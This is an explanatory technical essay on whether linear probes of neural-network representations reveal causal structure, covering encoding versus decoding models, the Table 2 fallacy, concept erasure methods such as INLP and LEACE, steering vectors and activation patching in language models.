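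When a probe predicts a response from earlier brain activity, the response can't have caused that activity, but the activity may have caused the response, or something else may have caused both. The researcher can't rule out a common cause by assigning responses at random.

A decoding model can mislead about which coordinates the stimulus affects, because it may rely on a suppressor variable that the stimulus doesn't affect or ignore a coordinate that the stimulus does affect. For example, if the stimulus affects h₂ only through h₁, then h₂ adds no information about the stimulus once the model has h₁. Haufe and colleagues argue more generally that interpreting a model's weights requires knowing how its training data arose.

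A decoding model can rely on two coordinates that have no effect on the response it predicts. Suppose an unrecorded signal drives both h₁ and the response, while h₂ adds noise to h₁. The model uses h₁ to estimate the signal and h₂ to cancel the noise, but changing either coordinate would not change the response.

Besides randomised stimuli, the rules need two assumptions that data cannot fully test. The first is the causal Markov condition, which states that once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything it does not affect, so a statistical dependence implies some causal connection. The second is faithfulness, which states that there are no further independences, such as those that arise when two effects cancel exactly. This lets us infer that there is no effect when we find no dependence.

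Faithfulness can fail in a balanced dataset. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for a favourable sentence and −1 for an unfavourable one, and inserting "not" reverses its sign. If half the original sentences are favourable, the coordinate is +1 for half of them with or without "not", so an encoding model shows no dependence on "not", even though inserting the word moves the coordinate up or down by 2 in every sentence. Weichwald and colleagues argue that exact cancellations are unlikely unless something in nature favours them, but a researcher can create one by balancing her data.

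### What comparing the two models adds

Fitting both kinds of model to the same data allows some conclusions that neither supports alone:

| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Label is a stimulus | Label is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Affected by the stimulus | May affect the response |
| Yes | No | Affected only indirectly | Does not affect the response directly |
| No | Yes | Not affected, but provides context | Has no effect, but provides context |
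| No | No | Not affected, no context | Has no effect, no context |

A direct effect is one that does not pass through any other measured coordinate, so measuring more coordinates can turn a direct effect into an indirect one. A coordinate that provides context, as a suppressor does, helps the model use the others.

Weichwald and colleagues tried the comparison on brain recordings from 17 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The strength of one brain rhythm varied with the instruction in all six sources they measured. But when a random forest predicted the instruction from all six together, only the two sources in sensorimotor and visual cortex added information that the others didn't provide. Weichwald and colleagues concluded that the instruction affected the other four only indirectly.

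This conclusion relies on treating a lack of evidence that a source is relevant as evidence that it is irrelevant. The paper counted a source as irrelevant if its p-value across the group was above 0.10, and one of the four sources had a p-value of 0.126. The paper notes that more data or a more powerful test could overturn such classifications.

Converting a linear probe's filter to a pattern gives the encoding model, so a researcher can make the comparison after fitting a single probe. Weichwald and colleagues add the condition that all the variables are jointly normal. Without joint normality, a zero in the pattern shows only that the coordinate and the score are uncorrelated, and they could still be nonlinearly dependent.

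### Applying the rules to a network

Weichwald and colleagues say that their rules hold for any encoding and decoding models trained on experimental data. They worked with brains, so applying the rules to networks is an inference. A label that describes the input, such as whether a statement is true, corresponds to a stimulus, and a label taken from the network's output, such as whether it answers "True", corresponds to a response.

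If a model judges 95% of statements correctly, the label for whether a statement is true and the label for whether the model judges it true almost always match, and probes trained on them may have very similar weights. The two labels still bear on different causal questions, and we can't answer either question from the weights because both probes are decoding models.

Switching to an encoding model is not enough to support a causal conclusion if the data come from ordinary text, because nobody randomised the label. In the earlier example with truth and length, three quarters of the true statements were long, so the average length coordinate differed by 3 between true and false statements. In an encoding model, that coordinate would appear relevant to truth, although truth has no effect on it.

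Randomised edits remove this problem. A researcher could take 1,000 unfinished statements of varying length, such as "The capital of France is", and flip a coin to decide whether to complete each with the right city or a wrong one. About half of the long statements would then be true, and the average difference in the length coordinate between true and false statements would be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.2. The difference-of-means direction computed from these data estimates the average causal effect of the edit on the representation.

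A network allows an even better comparison, because the researcher can run both versions of every statement and subtract one representation from the other. Nothing the two versions share can explain the difference. But a person can't read both versions in exactly the same state of mind.

Comparing a model's representations of a statement before and after an edit can show that the edit changed the representation, but not which aspect of the edit did so. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in "Paris is the capital of France" changes a word as well as the truth value. If every city appears equally often in true and false statements, the effects of individual words should largely average out, but the true statements may still be more predictable than the false ones, so the remaining difference may reflect predictability rather than truth.

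Comparing encoding with decoding models is less useful in a network than in a brain, because a network computes all the coordinates of a layer in parallel. Coordinates in the same layer therefore don't affect each other, and the distinction between direct and indirect effects only makes sense across layers.

Networks also lack the noise of brain recordings. If every text has its own representation, the representations will almost certainly remain distinct after a researcher drops one of the 768 coordinates, and a powerful enough classifier could recover the label from the rest. Every coordinate would then be irrelevant in decoding, and the rules would imply that the input affects each of them only indirectly, which is absurd. Restricting the classifier, for example to linear probes, avoids this problem, but the rules are then only rough guides.

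### A copy that later layers ignore

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a decoder that predicts a response from brain activity works in the same direction as the brain, from activity to behaviour. It can therefore serve as a model of how the brain produces the response, while a decoder for a stimulus works backwards. A probe for a network's output also follows the direction of computation, but this alone doesn't show that the probe has found what causes the output.

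Suppose h₁ is +1 when a network is about to answer "True" and −1 when it is about to answer "False", and h₂ is an exact copy of h₁. Later layers read only h₁, and the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" is 4h₁. As with the duplicate coordinates discussed earlier, an L2 (ridge) penalty gives h₁ and h₂ equal weights in a probe for the answer. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* gives the general rule for ridge regression, which is that each of k identical predictors gets about 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. Say the probe's weights are (2, 2):

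| Representation | Probe score | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −4 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 4 |

Changing either coordinate has the same effect on the probe score, but in the network, changing h₁ reverses the answer while changing h₂ has no effect. An L1 penalty could be even more misleading by keeping h₂ and setting the weight on h₁ to zero.

More data of the same kind would not help, because h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input. A network that computed 4h₂ or 2h₁ + 2h₂ would produce identical data. With 2h₁ + 2h₂, the probe's weights would be correct.

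The rules for combined models also fail here. Although h₁ directly affects the answer, the rules imply that neither coordinate does, because both vary with the answer and dropping either one does not worsen a refitted probe's performance. The exact copy violates faithfulness by making the answer independent of its direct cause, h₁, once h₂ is known.

Permutation importance gives a different result because it doesn't refit the probe. Shuffling h₂ changes about half of the scores to 0, so both coordinates appear relevant and the rules are inconclusive. Weichwald and colleagues warn that shuffling is biased toward making features appear relevant.

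If the copy is slightly imperfect, the data can in principle distinguish the two coordinates. If h₂ equals h₁ plus independent noise with variance 0.01, an unpenalised linear regression of the logit difference on both gives the correct weights, (4, 0). With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.1, in the same units as before, the weights are (1.99, 1.81), which are almost as misleading as those for the exact copy.

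Trained models also show mismatches between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B twice, once by their alignment with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, some tokens were decodable but had no effect on the count, while others influenced the count but could barely be decoded by probes.

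### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists have a name for the mistake of reading every coefficient in a regression as the same kind of causal effect. The first table in their papers usually describes the participants and the second lists the coefficients, so Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake after the second table. Their example is a logistic regression that estimates the effect of HIV infection on the risk of stroke:

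log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁(HIV) + β₂(smoking) + β₃(age)

Suppose age affects smoking, both affect the risk of HIV infection, and age, smoking and HIV all affect the risk of stroke. Then β₁ is the total effect of HIV, but β₂ is only the part of smoking's effect that does not pass through HIV, because the regression holds HIV status fixed. β₃ leaves out age's effects through smoking or HIV.

If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, β₁ is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the factor's only route to HIV. β₂ mixes the effect of smoking with that of the factor. β₃ is also biased, because age and the factor both affect how much people smoke. This makes them correlated among people who smoke the same amount, even though they are unrelated in the population as a whole.

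A researcher who regresses a network's output on activations from several layers can mistake a coefficient for a total effect. Suppose a is an activation in layer 5, m is an activation in layer 10, and m = 2a + e, where e comes from elsewhere in the network. If the output is 3m − a, an unpenalised regression finds a coefficient of −1 for a, which is the effect of raising a by 1 with m held fixed. But if m is not held fixed, raising a by 1 also raises m by 2, so the total effect on the output is 6 − 1 = 5, which has the opposite sign to the coefficient.

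*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial from the causal-diagram tool DAGitty, gives the rule of thumb that usually at most one coefficient in a regression is a total causal effect. A researcher who wants to estimate several total effects needs several regressions, each adjusting for different variables.

Coordinates in a single layer can't affect one another, so a coordinate's coefficient doesn't omit indirect effects through the others. Unmeasured causes can still bias the coefficients. For example, a probe often uses only the last token's vector, but an earlier token's vector may affect both that vector and, through later attention heads, the output. A coordinate of the last token's vector can then predict the output without affecting it.

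### Where networks are easier than brains, and where they are not

Brain areas send signals back and forth, and researchers record only a small part of their activity. In an artificial neural network, the researcher knows the order of computation, so she can rule out any effect of a later layer on an earlier one within a single forward pass. She can also record every activation, choose every input and repeat a run exactly.

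The regression is still difficult even when the researcher has every activation. She could account for the earlier token by including the vectors of all the tokens. But at 768 numbers per token, a text of 50 tokens has 38,400 numbers in each layer, usually far more than she has labelled examples. The penalty would again largely determine how the regression divides the weight among correlated coordinates.

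She can also inspect the weights of later layers. In the example with the copy, if they all gave h₂ a weight of exactly zero, she could conclude that those layers don't use it. But trained weights are rarely exactly zero, and the residual stream carries h₂ to every later layer, so she would have to trace many small contributions.

The choice of axes creates another difficulty. Rotating the axes in the copy example by 45 degrees gives the coordinates u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The logit difference 4h₁ becomes 2√2(u + v), so u and v affect the answer equally. But v is zero on every input, which makes it irrelevant in both encoding and decoding, so the rules wrongly imply that it has no effect.

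Kriegeskorte and Douglas discuss a related error in encoding models, the "feature fallacy". A set of features may predict brain activity well, but many other sets that span the same space would do so equally well, so good prediction is not evidence for those particular features. In a residual stream with arbitrary axes, it is therefore better to ask what happens when the representation moves in a given direction than which coordinates are causes.

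Properties of natural text are correlated, so a probe for one may detect another. Barez and colleagues give the example of part of speech and word frequency. Randomised edits can separate properties that a researcher can change independently, such as truth and length, but it is hard to make a text sarcastic without changing anything else.

Editing the input can't isolate the effect of one coordinate on the output, because an edit usually changes thousands of other activations too. To measure that effect, the researcher has to change the coordinate itself while holding the rest of the layer fixed.

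## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe can read a property that a network's training task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by making a property useless in the training data. Their networks learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a network on only the 69,652 sentence pairs, from a dataset of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of all the pairs, where tense varied. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

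These are the probe accuracies for one of their architectures, with chance at 50%:

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they were not linear, but the comparison holds the probe fixed. Much of the accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

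The synthetic experiment mentioned earlier added the letter "c" at random, and probes detected it less accurately in networks with smaller representations. A network with spare capacity seems to retain information that training doesn't push it to discard.

The experiment shows that probe accuracy is about the same whether or not using the property would help the network with its task, so we can't tell from the accuracy whether the network uses it. The experiment doesn't quite show that the networks ignored tense, because a network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one.

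### Removing a property

To find out what a network uses, a researcher has to change the representation and measure the effect on the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) edited a representation until linear probes could no longer find a property in it, passed the edited version to the rest of the network, and measured how much worse the network performed its usual task.

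They removed properties by iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which comes from *Null It Out* (2020). It starts by fitting a linear probe with weights w. It then subtracts the part of every representation that lies along w:

h ← h − w(w·h)/‖w‖²

The probe's score is now the same for every input. INLP fits a new probe to the edited representations and repeats the subtraction until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class. If the property has many classes, each round removes one direction per class.

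One round is usually not enough. In the earlier example with the filter (1, 2), the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the best probe is 99.0% accurate. Subtracting the part along (1, 2) moves the means only to (1.2, −0.6) and (−1.2, 0.6), leaving them 89% as far apart as before, and a new probe is still 90.1% accurate. The second round removes the only direction left, and every representation becomes (0, 0).

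Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so accuracy started at 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
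|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations with well over 80% accuracy, yet removing the boundary information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags did far more damage than removing random directions. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, removing the part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences they inspected, BERT then predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

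A null result of this kind applies only to the layer where the researcher removes the property. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did lower accuracy, so BERT may use them in those layers but not in the final one.

### When the control removes everything

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. They compared INLP with two methods that remove only one direction per class. Mean projection, proposed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removes the direction from the mean of all the other classes to the mean of each class. LEACE, explained below, makes the smallest edit that hides the property from linear probes. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, then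 after removing equally many random directions:

| Method | Grammatical relation | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7%, 4.7% | 14.6%, 4.9% | 73.0%, 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5%, 94.0% | 65.4%, 93.9% | 86.9%, 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8%, 93.7% | 71.0%, 94.0% | 90.2%, 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, grammatical relations and the 45 tags, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, which amnesic probing treats as no evidence that BERT uses them. But INLP had removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for the tags, in a space of only 768 dimensions. The control removes the same number of random directions, and 779 of those almost certainly span the whole space, so removing them deletes the entire representation. INLP's directions overlap, so removing them can leave part of it intact. The random control was therefore bound to do at least as much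 damage, whether or not BERT uses these properties.

Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem by removing only 41, 45 and 12 directions. With both methods, removing the property did clear damage, while removing random directions did almost none. The size of the effect still depends on the method. Removing the 12 tags caused a drop of 21 percentage points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. BERT seems to use part of speech to predict words, but much of the damage in the original experiment probably came from other information that INLP deleted.

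A second control supports this. The researchers gave the true labels back to the edited model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. For grammatical relations, this restored accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP.

### Erasing a property with one edit

Belrose and colleagues introduced the third method, least-squares concept erasure, in *LEACE* (2023). It rests on the theorem that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant predictor if and only if every class has the same mean representation. The theorem covers every convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards), including the logistic loss.

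Suppose first that the two classes have the same mean representation. Because the probe's score is linear, its average over a class is the score of the class's mean representation, so both classes have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on each class is at least the loss from giving every member that average score. A constant predictor that gives every example this score therefore does at least as well as the probe.

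Now suppose the means differ. Start from the best constant predictor, a logistic regression with w = 0 that gives everyone the probability π, the share of positive examples. The slope of its average loss with respect to w is

π(1 − π)(μ₋ − μ₊)

This is nonzero, so a small step along μ₊ − μ₋ lowers the loss, and a linear probe can beat the constant.

To hide a property from linear probes, then, it is enough to make the class means equal. Many edits do this, and LEACE chooses the one with the smallest average squared change to the representation. It first rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and then undoes the rescaling. For two classes, the result simplifies to

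r(h) = h − d (w·(h − μ))/(w·d)

where μ is the overall mean, d = μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference of means and w = Cov(h)⁻¹d is the least-squares filter. LEACE uses the filter to measure how much of the property is present and subtracts that amount along the difference-of-means direction. These are the edits in the example with the filter (1, 2):

| Edit | Result | Best probe afterwards | Average squared change |
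|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | one direction left | 90.1% | 0.53 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.42 |
| Mean projection | (0, h₂) | 50% | 3.27 |
| LEACE | (−2h₂, h₂) | 50% | 2.67 |

LEACE replaces h₁ with −2h₂, the best estimate of the noise in h₁. This removes the signal but keeps the part of h₁ that is predictable from h₂.

### What a linear eraser leaves behind

Kumar and colleagues objected in 2022 that removal methods built on probes can damage other features or fail to remove the concept. A probe may put weight on features that merely correlate with the concept, so removing its direction also removes part of those features. LEACE partly addresses these problems by making the smallest edit that prevents any linear probe from achieving a lower loss than a constant prediction. But the edit can still change other features, and a nonlinear probe may still recover the concept.

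Both problems appear in the earlier example where one coordinate encodes truth (±1) and the other length (±3), and three quarters of the true statements are long but only one quarter of the false ones. LEACE makes the first coordinate nearly zero and turns the second into 0.97h₂ − 1.45h₁. Leaving out the noise, and with equally many true and false statements, the second coordinate becomes:

| Statement | Share | Before | After |
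|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | 3/8 | 3 | 1.45 |
| True, short | 1/8 | −3 | −4.35 |
| False, long | 1/8 | 3 | 4.35 |
| False, short | 3/8 | −3 | −1.45 |

The average is now zero for both true and false statements, as the theorem requires. But the edit has also changed the length coordinate, because length was correlated with truth. If the network's output then gets worse, the cause may be the loss of information about truth or the change in the length coordinate.

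Truth is also easy to recover. If we call a statement true whenever its value is positive, we are right 75% of the time, even though no linear probe can beat a constant on logistic loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which can show that a linear score is informative even when the class means are equal. Among the long statements alone, a linear probe can separate true from false as well as it could before the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts LEACE's condition, which covers the whole dataset, with one that applies separately within each class of the main task. A later MLP block isn't limited to linear read-outs, so it could use all four values to recover truth completely.

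Elazar and colleagues found that later layers can recover a property removed from an earlier one. When they removed linear information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing, so that no layer receives the property in linear form from the one before. This intervention is stronger, but attention and MLP blocks can still use the nonlinear traces that remain.

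The network may have used a trace that the eraser missed, even if removing the property leaves the output unchanged. If the output gets worse, the eraser may have damaged something else. The controls make such damage less likely, but removing random directions tests only for damage that any edit of that size would cause, not for damage to a feature that correlates with the property.

### Adding a direction

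The opposite intervention is to add a vector. If a researcher adds α times a direction d to a representation, the probe score changes by

w·(h + αd) + b − (w·h + b) = α(w·d)

Adding αd to the representation changes the probe's score by the same amount whatever the network does with the new representation. If d is the probe's own weight vector w, the score rises by α‖w‖², which is positive for any probe when α is positive, including a probe trained on random labels. A rise in the score therefore isn't evidence that the intervention affected the network, so the researcher has to look at the network's output.

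In the earlier example with an exact copy, the probe's weights were (2, 2) but the network's logit difference was 4h₁. These are the effects of adding three different vectors:

| Added vector | Change in probe score | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 4 |

The probe score can rise by the same amount whether the output changes a lot or not at all, and the output can change while the score stays the same.

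Two interventions that change the probe's score equally can affect later layers differently. In the example with the filter (1, 2), the two class means differ by 3 in score. Adding (3, 0), the difference of means, moves the average negative example exactly onto the average positive one. Adding (0.6, 1.2), which points along the filter, also raises the score by 3, but it shifts h₁ by only 0.6 and shifts h₂ by three times its standard deviation, although the class has no effect on h₂. A later layer that uses h₁ would respond much less to the second intervention, and one that uses h₂ would receive a value that rarely occurs.

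Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of direction by intervening on language models' representations of true and false statements. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), the difference-of-means direction had more causal influence on the outputs than the logistic-regression direction, which is why that paper uses difference-of-means probes. From the algebra, we would expect this result if later layers respond mainly to the variation that the property usually causes, but that may not be true of every network.

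### Reading directions and steering directions

Lee and colleagues describe how Park and colleagues tried in 2024 to relate the direction for measuring a concept to the direction for changing it. Suppose the final layer has two dimensions, and the output layer measures gender along g = (1, 1) and language along f = (0, 1). Adding g to a representation raises the gender score by 2 and the language score by 1, so using g to change "king" to "queen" would also make a French word more likely. Adding s = (1, 0) instead raises the gender score by 1 without changing the language score.

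Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product x·y with xᵀMy, where M is a matrix chosen so that concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions. They call this the causal inner product. In the example, a suitable matrix is

M = (ggᵀ + ffᵀ)⁻¹ = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]

With this M, gᵀMf = 0, as required. Multiplying the reading direction g by M gives Mg = (1, 0), the steering direction s. So the matrix that makes the concepts orthogonal also converts the reading direction into the steering direction. Here M depends on what the output layer reads, while the conversion from a filter to a pattern depends on how the representations vary.

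In tests on the last layer of LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues found linear directions for concepts such as gender, translation from English to French, and the relation between a country and its capital. The directions for independent concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Lee and colleagues cite later work that weakens this evidence, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. The theory starts from pairs of words that differ in one concept, so it doesn't extend naturally to a feature like "the Golden Gate Bridge", which has no obvious opposite. Like the other main theoretical results on linear representations, it applies only to the last layer.

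### Separate features for the probe and the output

Palit and colleagues compared what produces a probe score with what produces the next token. They used attribution graphs, the method described earlier that replaces a model's MLP blocks with more interpretable features and traces how those features affect a target. The target is normally the next token's logit, but in their variant, concept-targeted attribution, it is a linear probe's score.

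They trained difference-of-means probes for four concepts at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept. For each concept, they worked at the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply. They then built two graphs for each of 50 prompts, one for the probe score and one for the next token, and kept the features that accounted for 80% of the effect. This gave three groups: features only in the probe's graph, features only in the output's graph, and features in both. They deleted each group in turn. Each cell gives the probe score after deletion and the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed:

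| Concept (layer) | Original score | Probe-only features deleted | Output-only features deleted | Shared features deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (22) | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% | 101.8, 100% | 36.5, 38% |
| Sentiment (21) | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% | 28.7, 100% | 0.6, 30% |
| Reasoning (15) | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% | −20.9, 92% | −11.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness (14) | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% | 41.8, 100% | 2.9, 67% |

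For toxicity, deleting about 190 probe-only features cut the probe's score by 60% and changed no next tokens. Deleting about 347 output-only features changed every next token but barely changed the score. These results would be hard to guess from the probe's 90% accuracy.

The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Deleting the probe-only features lowered the score by 29% and changed the next token on a quarter of the prompts, while deleting the shared features lowered the score by 93% and changed the next token on two thirds. Much of what the truthfulness probe reads therefore comes from features that also help determine the next token.

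The table doesn't support as clean a division as Palit and colleagues draw between the circuits behind a model's internal concepts and those behind its outputs. Even for toxicity, the 166 shared features lowered the score more than the probe-only ones did. The selection method also favours a separation, since a feature counts as probe-only only if its estimated effect on the next token is small. The deletions confirm that those estimates were good, but some separation was likely from the start. Deleting the same number of random features would show how easily the next token changes in general.

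They repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B:

| Concept (layer) | Original score | Probe-only features deleted | Output-only features deleted | Shared features deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (14) | 0.43 | −0.10, 0% | 0.43, 100% | 0.67, 78% |
| Sentiment (15) | −0.47 | 2.40, 0% | −0.48, 100% | 0.45, 25% |
| Reasoning (9) | 0.60 | 0.39, 0% | 0.57, 100% | −0.33, 58% |
| Truthfulness (1) | 0.11 | 0.11, 0% | 0.09, 100% | 0.08, 17% |

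The next tokens follow the same pattern as in Gemma, but the probe scores are less convincing. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, and deleting its 11 or so features had no measurable effect, so this case can't count as a replication. For sentiment, the deletion moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40, five times as large with the opposite sign, although Palit and colleagues say it reduced the score's size. Deleting the shared toxicity features raised the score, when one would expect it to fall.

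The graphs also give clues about what the probes detect. In Gemma, two features in the first layer accounted for much of the toxicity score, one responding to insults about intelligence and the other to swear words and slurs. A feature that responds to place names was among the most informative for the truthfulness probe, whose training data included statements about cities. Such evidence complements testing a probe on new data because it suggests which confounds to test for.

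An unchanged next token is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. Palit and colleagues recorded only whether the most likely token changed, so a fall in its probability from 0.9 to 0.5 would count as no effect. The concept may also affect only later tokens, which can attend to the earlier vector. A model that has just read a toxic message might write "The" whether or not it represents the message as toxic, then refuse in one case and comply in the other. A changed token is hard to interpret too, because replacing "big" with "large" counts as much as replacing "yes" with "no". To test whether a toxicity representation affects behaviour, a researcher would have to let the model finish its answer in both cases and compare the answers.

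### Pathways that are normally dormant

Even a clear effect on the output can be misleading. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that intervening on a subspace of a representation can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose h₁ is +1 or −1 depending on some property, but later layers don't use h₁. Suppose also that h₂ is 0 on every input and the output is 4h₂. The output is then always 0, so the property has no effect on it.

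Now a researcher takes an input with representation (−1, 0) and replaces its component along the direction (1, 1) with that of another input, whose representation is (1, 0). The two representations differ by 2 in h₁, and the component of this difference along (1, 1) is (1, 1). The edited representation is therefore (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 4. The correlation with the property comes from h₁ and the effect on the output comes from h₂, but the result makes it look as if the direction (1, 1) both carries the property and controls the output.

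Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this argument defines an illusion too broadly, since the definition also covers explanations that are intuitively correct. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. Their reply is a fair warning against dismissing every subspace intervention, but it doesn't remove the problem in the example, where no input produces the edited representation (0, 1).

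A simple check is to replace the whole representation as well. Here that gives (1, 0) and an output of 0, so the full replacement has no effect. The partial replacement does have one, and this mismatch should make the researcher suspicious. The danger is greatest for methods that search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, because they would find (1, 1). A logistic regression would give h₂ no weight here, since h₂ never varies. But in a real network most coordinates vary a little, and a probe can put large weights on low-variance coordinates to cancel noise.

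Removal can also produce representations that never otherwise occur in the network. Suppose all representations score between 48 and 52 along some direction, with one class scoring slightly higher. INLP sets this score to 0 for every input, which shifts each score by about 50 to remove a difference of a few points. LEACE measures from the overall mean, so it keeps the scores near 50. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each of INLP's projections also shortens the vector, and repeated projections eventually reduce it to zero. If a normalisation step follows, it enlarges whatever is left.

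With steering, the size of α determines how far the representation moves. A reasonable starting value shifts an example by about the distance between the class means. An effect that appears only at ten times that distance shows how the network would respond to an extreme input, but is little evidence of how it treats ordinary ones. Adding a random vector of the same length is again a useful control.

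### Replacing activations with real ones

Activation patching reduces this problem by using activations that the network has produced itself. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then runs the base input again with one activation replaced by its value from the source run. Let LD be the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. The normalised effect is

(LD_patched − LD_base)/(LD_source − LD_base)

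If the base run gives 3, the source run gives −2 and the patched run gives −1, the effect is −4/−5 = 0.8, so replacing that one activation produced 80% of the change from the base run to the source run.

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) used patching alongside logistic-regression probes on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The models had to fill a gap with "able" or "unable" in sentences like "She trained hard, so she was ___ to win". Changing "so" to "yet" or negating the first verb reverses the correct answer. The probes predicted the model's answer, the sentiment of the verb, and the sentiment of the whole clause once any negation is taken into account.

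In LLaMA, patching the attention output at "so" or "yet" changed the answer only in early and middle layers. Patching it at the last token had an effect in later middle layers. Replacing a layer's entire output at the last token did little in the early layers but reversed the answer from around layer 15 of 32. By then, the information seems to have moved from the connecting word to the end of the prompt. A probe on the vector for "so" or "yet" in a late layer could probably still tell the two words apart, although replacing that vector no longer changes the answer.

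Patching also cancels effects unrelated to the property. Bhattacharyya and Wein found that the attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 pushed LLaMA towards "unable" whichever answer was correct. If a push is the same for both inputs, replacing one activation with the other cancels it.

Their probes and patches share sentences but do not test the same thing, because patching replaces a whole vector and a probe reads only one direction in it. A closer test would replace just the component along the probe's direction:

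h_patched = h_base + w(w·(h_source − h_base))/‖w‖²

Suppose replacing the whole vector changes the logit difference by −5. If replacing only the component along w changes it by −4, most of the effect comes from the direction the probe reads, provided the patched vector still resembles real ones. If the change is −0.2, the probe reads information that later layers hardly use at that position. As a further check, replacing everything except that component should mostly preserve the original answer in the first case and reverse it in the second.
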